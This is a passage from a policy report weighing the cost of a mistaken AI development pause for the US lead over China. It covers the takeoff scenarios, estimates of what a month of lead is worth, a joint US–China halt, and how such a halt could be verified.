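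In the no-takeoff case, a lead of a few months stays the same size. Most firms would notice little difference, and either country could regain the lead later. Cyber operations are the main exception. IFP says that AI's cyber capabilities double about every five months, so a 6.5-month lead makes the leader about 2.5 times as capable. After the 12-month halt in our example, the American advantage falls to about 7% if China slows down. If China keeps its old speed, it becomes more than twice as capable as the United States. That is a real loss, but defenders could reduce it by using the models they already had to fix weaknesses during the halt.

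The safe-takeoff case could be far more serious. By the end of Gan's takeoff, AI research runs ten times as fast as at the start, so a 6.5-month lead then equals more than five years of progress at the original pace. A country with that advantage might be able to make it permanent. CNAS (2026), a Washington think-tank, warns that Chinese developers are gaining from American models just as AI nears the point where it could speed up its own development. In this case the alarm is wrong only about humans losing control of AI, and it would still matter a great deal which humans controlled it.

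### Putting a number on a lost lead

Neither Anthropic nor Furman puts a figure on the value of a month of lead. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, describes asking people in Washington how far ahead of China would be far enough. Nobody seemed to have a clear answer, and Qian worries that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against slowing down. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, puts the lead at six to nine months and concludes that "every month counts", but that doesn't establish how much each month is worth.

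Anthropic's measures against distillation offer weak evidence of what a lead over China is worth. Hindustan Times reports that the company might give up 5% to 7% of its revenue because of them. If the measures worked perfectly and distillation is worth 6.5 months to China, Anthropic would be paying around 1% of its revenue for each month of lead. But the measures also protect Anthropic's own sales, so we can infer little from this figure about the lead's value to a country.

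For the safe-takeoff case, we can at least identify the numbers an estimate would need. Suppose a one-year halt raises the chance that China controls the first superintelligence by 20 percentage points, and that this outcome would destroy a tenth of the future's value. The expected loss is 0.2 × 0.1, or 2% of that value. We found earlier that deaths during a one-year delay would deprive living people of about 0.7% of what a safe launch would give them, so the lost lead would matter nearly three times as much. If the chance rose by only five points and the outcome were only 1% worse, the loss would be 0.05% and would hardly matter. All four inputs are invented, and informed people could defend any of them.

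The lost lead matters most to people who count future generations. On the impersonal view, a year's delay to a billion-year future loses only a billionth of its value, but a worse government that lasted forever would reduce the value of every later year. Even the 0.05% loss would then be 500,000 times the loss from the delay. Greenblatt's estimate, in which the risk of AI falling into worse hands accounts for nearly all the loss from waiting, follows the same logic.

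Some of the loss is also a transfer. If Chinese companies win customers from American ones, the United States loses income but the world as a whole may not. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies would win all the sales American ones lost. The Chinese government would count the whole change as a gain. Lost ground harms the world only if the new leader would use AI worse than the old one, which is a judgement about governments more than technology.

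A government could also prepare for a pause by widening the lead beforehand. IFP thinks that ending distillation would add about seven months, that stricter chip controls would add several more, and that the lead could exceed two years in the best case. The AI Futures Project estimates that proper enforcement would cost a few hundred million dollars. It expects a strong lead that lasts to 2035 or beyond with that enforcement, and a slight lead that almost disappears by 2030 without it. These estimates are optimistic and come from people who support the controls. But if they are even roughly right, enforcing the rules before a pause begins is the cheapest way to reduce the cost of a mistaken one.

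### If both countries stop

A joint halt would remove the main reason to expect a lost lead, because the rival would stop too. If the agreement freezes each country where it stands, the United States keeps its lead, and China has little reason to sign. But if it sets one ceiling for both, as Plan A does, China can keep training until it reaches the ceiling. The United States could then lose its existing lead of six or seven months, but China couldn't use the halt to move ahead.

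A joint halt increases the other costs of a false alarm. If only one country halts, progress may continue elsewhere, but if both leading countries stop, progress is delayed for everybody for the full length of the halt. Bostrom's worry that a strict international ban could become permanent also applies.

Each government would also need to know that the other was complying. IFP wants American intelligence agencies to look for unreported data centres using satellite and infrared images and records of chip sales. It compares this to their tracking of nuclear material in support of International Atomic Energy Agency investigations. Engineers would need ways to check what a declared data centre is doing without seeing its secrets. Most of the promising methods are not yet working prototypes, so a joint halt in the near future would depend heavily on spying.

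Imperfect verification can still protect the lead. Suppose China secretly kept a tenth of its computing power working on frontier models. At IFP's rate, this hidden project would start nearly 24 months behind on its own resources, compared with 13 for the whole country. It could copy the frozen American models but would need about two years to pass them. A small secret project is therefore a minor threat during a one-year halt, unless new algorithms need far fewer chips.

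Furman sees enormous common interest between the United States and China. He visited China in May 2026 and found sincere concern about AI safety and lost jobs. Anthropic also favours talks on safety but thinks they are most likely to succeed while the United States is far ahead. A large lead would give American negotiators more to offer and threaten with, but it would also make a freeze less attractive to China, because China would be agreeing to stay behind.

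A much longer halt could erase the American lead in both models and computing power. IFP estimates that American and allied factories can produce 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as Chinese ones. If a joint halt lasted until the late 2030s and China had learned to make advanced chips by then, the two countries might resume with similar models and computing power, even if neither had broken the agreement.
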